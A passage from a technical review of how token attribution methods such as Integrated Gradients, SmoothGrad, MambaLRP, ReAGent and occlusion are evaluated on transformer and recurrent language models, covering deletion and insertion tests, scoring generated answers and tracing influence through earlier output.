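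Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used this measure in designing MambaLRP, both to justify the rule for the output gate and to choose the highest-scoring of eight combinations of LRP rules for their image model. They ran IG and SmoothGrad with standard settings. MambaLRP's lead is large enough that tuning is unlikely to explain all of it, but a comparison by researchers without a competing method would be more convincing.

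*MambaLIFT* (2026) compares a new method with gradient × input, SmoothGrad, IG and MambaLRP on VMamba, a family of image models. To avoid tuning on the test data, it chooses settings on one set of images and runs the final test on another. But the comparison may favor the paper's own method, and image results may not carry over to words.

Two arXiv searches, one limited to work from 2025 onwards, found no study that reports insertion and deletion results separately for both IG and SmoothGrad on a recurrent language model. The searches covered only arXiv, so such a study may exist. *MambaLRP* comes closest, but it reports $\Delta A$, which equals the insertion area minus the deletion area if both tests use the same replacement. Readers therefore cannot tell from $\Delta A$ whether the two tests disagree, as they do about IG and SmoothGrad on photographs. Its models were also fine-tuned classifiers,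 not next-word predictors.

### One target score for many tokens

A language model that answers a question makes a new prediction for every token of the answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines token attribution for this case as giving each part of the input one score for its influence on the complete generated sequence. The natural target score is the log-probability of the answer $y$ given the prompt $x$, which is a sum over its $m$ tokens:

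$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

For gradient × input, IG, SmoothGrad and occlusion, explaining this sum gives the same result as explaining each token separately and adding the scores, provided the answer stays fixed and the settings are the same. However, the sum includes the prompt's influence on every token in the answer, even those that don't interest the user. In "The director is Martha Coolidge", a user probably cares about the name, not "The" or "is".

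Huang and Chan instead grade the explanation at every fifth generated token and average the results. Their comparison on two generation tasks includes ReAGent, which Zhixue Zhao and Boxuan Shan designed for generated text in 2024. ReAGent replaces some of the preceding tokens with plausible alternatives from RoBERTa, measures how much the probability of the next token falls, and updates the scores of the replaced tokens. It repeats this until a few top-scored tokens are enough to keep the prediction among the model's top candidates.

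On soft sufficiency, corrected for how much text remains, IG beat ReAGent and ReAGent beat random scores on both tasks, for both Llama and Mistral. On corrected soft comprehensiveness, ReAGent did worse than random in all four cases, while IG beat random on both tasks for one model and on neither for the other. Huang and Chan limited ReAGent's search to save computation, which may have hurt its results. RoBERTa can also put back the information that ReAGent is meant to remove, like the generated snow in the husky example.

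### What if the answer changes?

Deleting part of a prompt may lead the model to write a different answer. Most tests avoid this problem by feeding the model its original answer and measuring how probable that answer still is. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) keeps the generated tokens fixed in this way for its deletion and insertion tests on models that take images and text as input. It removes or restores the input tokens in at most 20 groups, so each test needs at most 21 runs of the model.

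Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, also score a fixed answer, but average over the tokens that could have stood at each position of the prompt. With $r$ as the answer, $p$ as the prompt and $p_{t \to v}$ as the prompt with token $v$ at position $t$, the score is

$$R_t = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(r \mid p_{t \to v})\, P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)}$$

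A language model predicts only from left to right, so the method uses Bayes' rule to calculate how likely $v$ is given the text on both sides. In a made-up example, the answer has a probability of 0.6 with the real token and 0.1 with the only alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes the real token 20% likely, the denominator is 0.2 and the score is log(0.6/0.2), or 1.10. If the rest makes it 95% likely, the score is only 0.04. A word that readers could guess from its context therefore scores close to zero, even when the model relies on it.

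The experiments used seven prompts and eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. One prompt began with "Passage:", stated that NASA launched the Cassini probe in 1997, and asked for the launch year. A small Llama model gave a rambling answer, and the second half of the word "Passage" had a negative score. When Shilpika and colleagues replaced "Passage" with "Sentence", the model answered more coherently, beginning with "The answer is 1997".

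They also replaced each prompt token with its most likely alternatives, had the models generate new answers, and counted how often the original answer was repeated exactly. This happened less often when they replaced high-scoring tokens than when they replaced tokens with scores near zero. The result supports the scores without relying on a fixed answer, although requiring an exact match means that even a harmless rewording counts as a change.

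Finally, they compared their method with five others, including gradient × input, occlusion and ReAGent, using infidelity, a deletion test, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In most cases, it did better than the others or nearly as well. Like occlusion, it has an advantage here, because both the score and the deletion test replace tokens and measure the log-probability of the same answer. The comparison omits IG and SmoothGrad, and seven prompts are too few for a general ranking. Computing the score also takes many model runs, one for every vocabulary token at each prompt position.

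### Deleting sentences and tracing influence through the answer

Deleting one word at a time is impractical for long prompts, so evaluators often delete whole sentences. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) delete sentences from prompts that require several steps of reasoning. They compute an IG score between two sentences by averaging the token scores over all pairs of tokens in the two sentences.

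They object to adding up only the prompt's direct influence on each generated token, because the prompt can also act through earlier parts of the answer. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Martha Coolidge directed the film" and asks how many letters lie between the first and last letters of the director's first name. The model first writes "The director is Martha" and then "4". Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the first generated sentence draws 90% of its influence from the film sentence and 10% from the question, while the "4" draws 10% from the film sentence, 20% from the question and 70% from the first generated sentence. The direct scores for the "4" rank the question above the film sentence, 0.2 to 0.1. Tracing influence back through the first generated sentence gives the film sentence 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.73 and the question 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.27.

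For longer answers, Walker and Ewetz set negative scores to zero, rescale the scores for each generated token or sentence to add up to 1, and store them in a matrix $A$. The total influence along all paths is

$$Y = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. This works with any attribution method, but it discards evidence against an answer. Rescaling also hides how strongly the prompt affected each part of the answer.

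The tests used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and replaced prompt sentences with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for 500 questions that need several pieces of information.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, direct | Llama 3 8B, traced | Qwen 3 8B, direct | Qwen 3 8B, traced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
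| IG | 0.474 | 0.412 | 0.395 | 0.361 |
| ReAGent | 0.358 | 0.319 | 0.307 | 0.233 |
| Occlusion, log-probability | 0.341 | 0.307 | 0.305 | 0.230 |
| Occlusion, whole next-word distribution | 0.332 | 0.320 | 0.249 | 0.236 |

Tracing improved every method in all the deletion results, by an average of 11% to 16% depending on the dataset. The 40% figure that readers may see quoted comes from a different measure, of whether the sentences needed to solve a mathematics problem receive roughly equal shares of the credit. That is a measure of plausibility, because a model need not use those sentences equally.

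IG's poor results are harder to interpret. Both versions of occlusion replace sentences with the same end-of-sequence tokens that the deletion test uses, which favours occlusion. IG was run with only 20 steps. Without a random ranking for comparison, it is unclear how far above chance any method is. Walker and Ewetz report no insertion test and do not include SmoothGrad. Because the methods score whole sentences, the results don't show whether a method picks out the right word within a sentence.

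### Which of these results apply to recurrent models?

Huang and Chan, Shilpika and colleagues, and Walker and Ewetz tested only transformers on generated text. The formulas for summing log-probabilities, averaging over replacements and tracing influence can also be computed for a recurrent model, but the measured gains and the order of the methods may well be different.

Sentence deletion is a particular concern because replacing a sentence with end-of-sequence tokens could erase everything before it from a recurrent model's state, as blank vectors did in Hao's automaton LSTM. These tokens often separate unrelated texts in training data, so the model may learn to clear its state when it reads one. A transformer can still attend to the earlier sentences directly.

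Tracing could matter more for recurrent models if they rely heavily on the tokens they have just generated. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Mamba-130M to generate ten more tokens for each of 127 long texts. MambaLRP assigned most of the relevance to the last few tokens, but it also identified relevant tokens thousands of positions back. Llama 3 relied more on tokens at intermediate distances, but it is much larger and was trained differently, so the architecture may not be the cause.

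They also hid a passkey in a long text and asked a fine-tuned Mamba-2.8B to repeat it. In one case the model correctly produced the last part of "6300", but MambaLRP attributed this output to the unrelated phrase "Pass the key to room 6300". They conclude that the model was right for the wrong reason, but they did not delete the phrase to check. Deleting it might not change the answer, because the model could then copy the number from the sentences that state the passkey. Changing the room number to 6400 and leaving the passkey as it is would be a better test, since a model that copies from the wrong phrase should then give the wrong answer.
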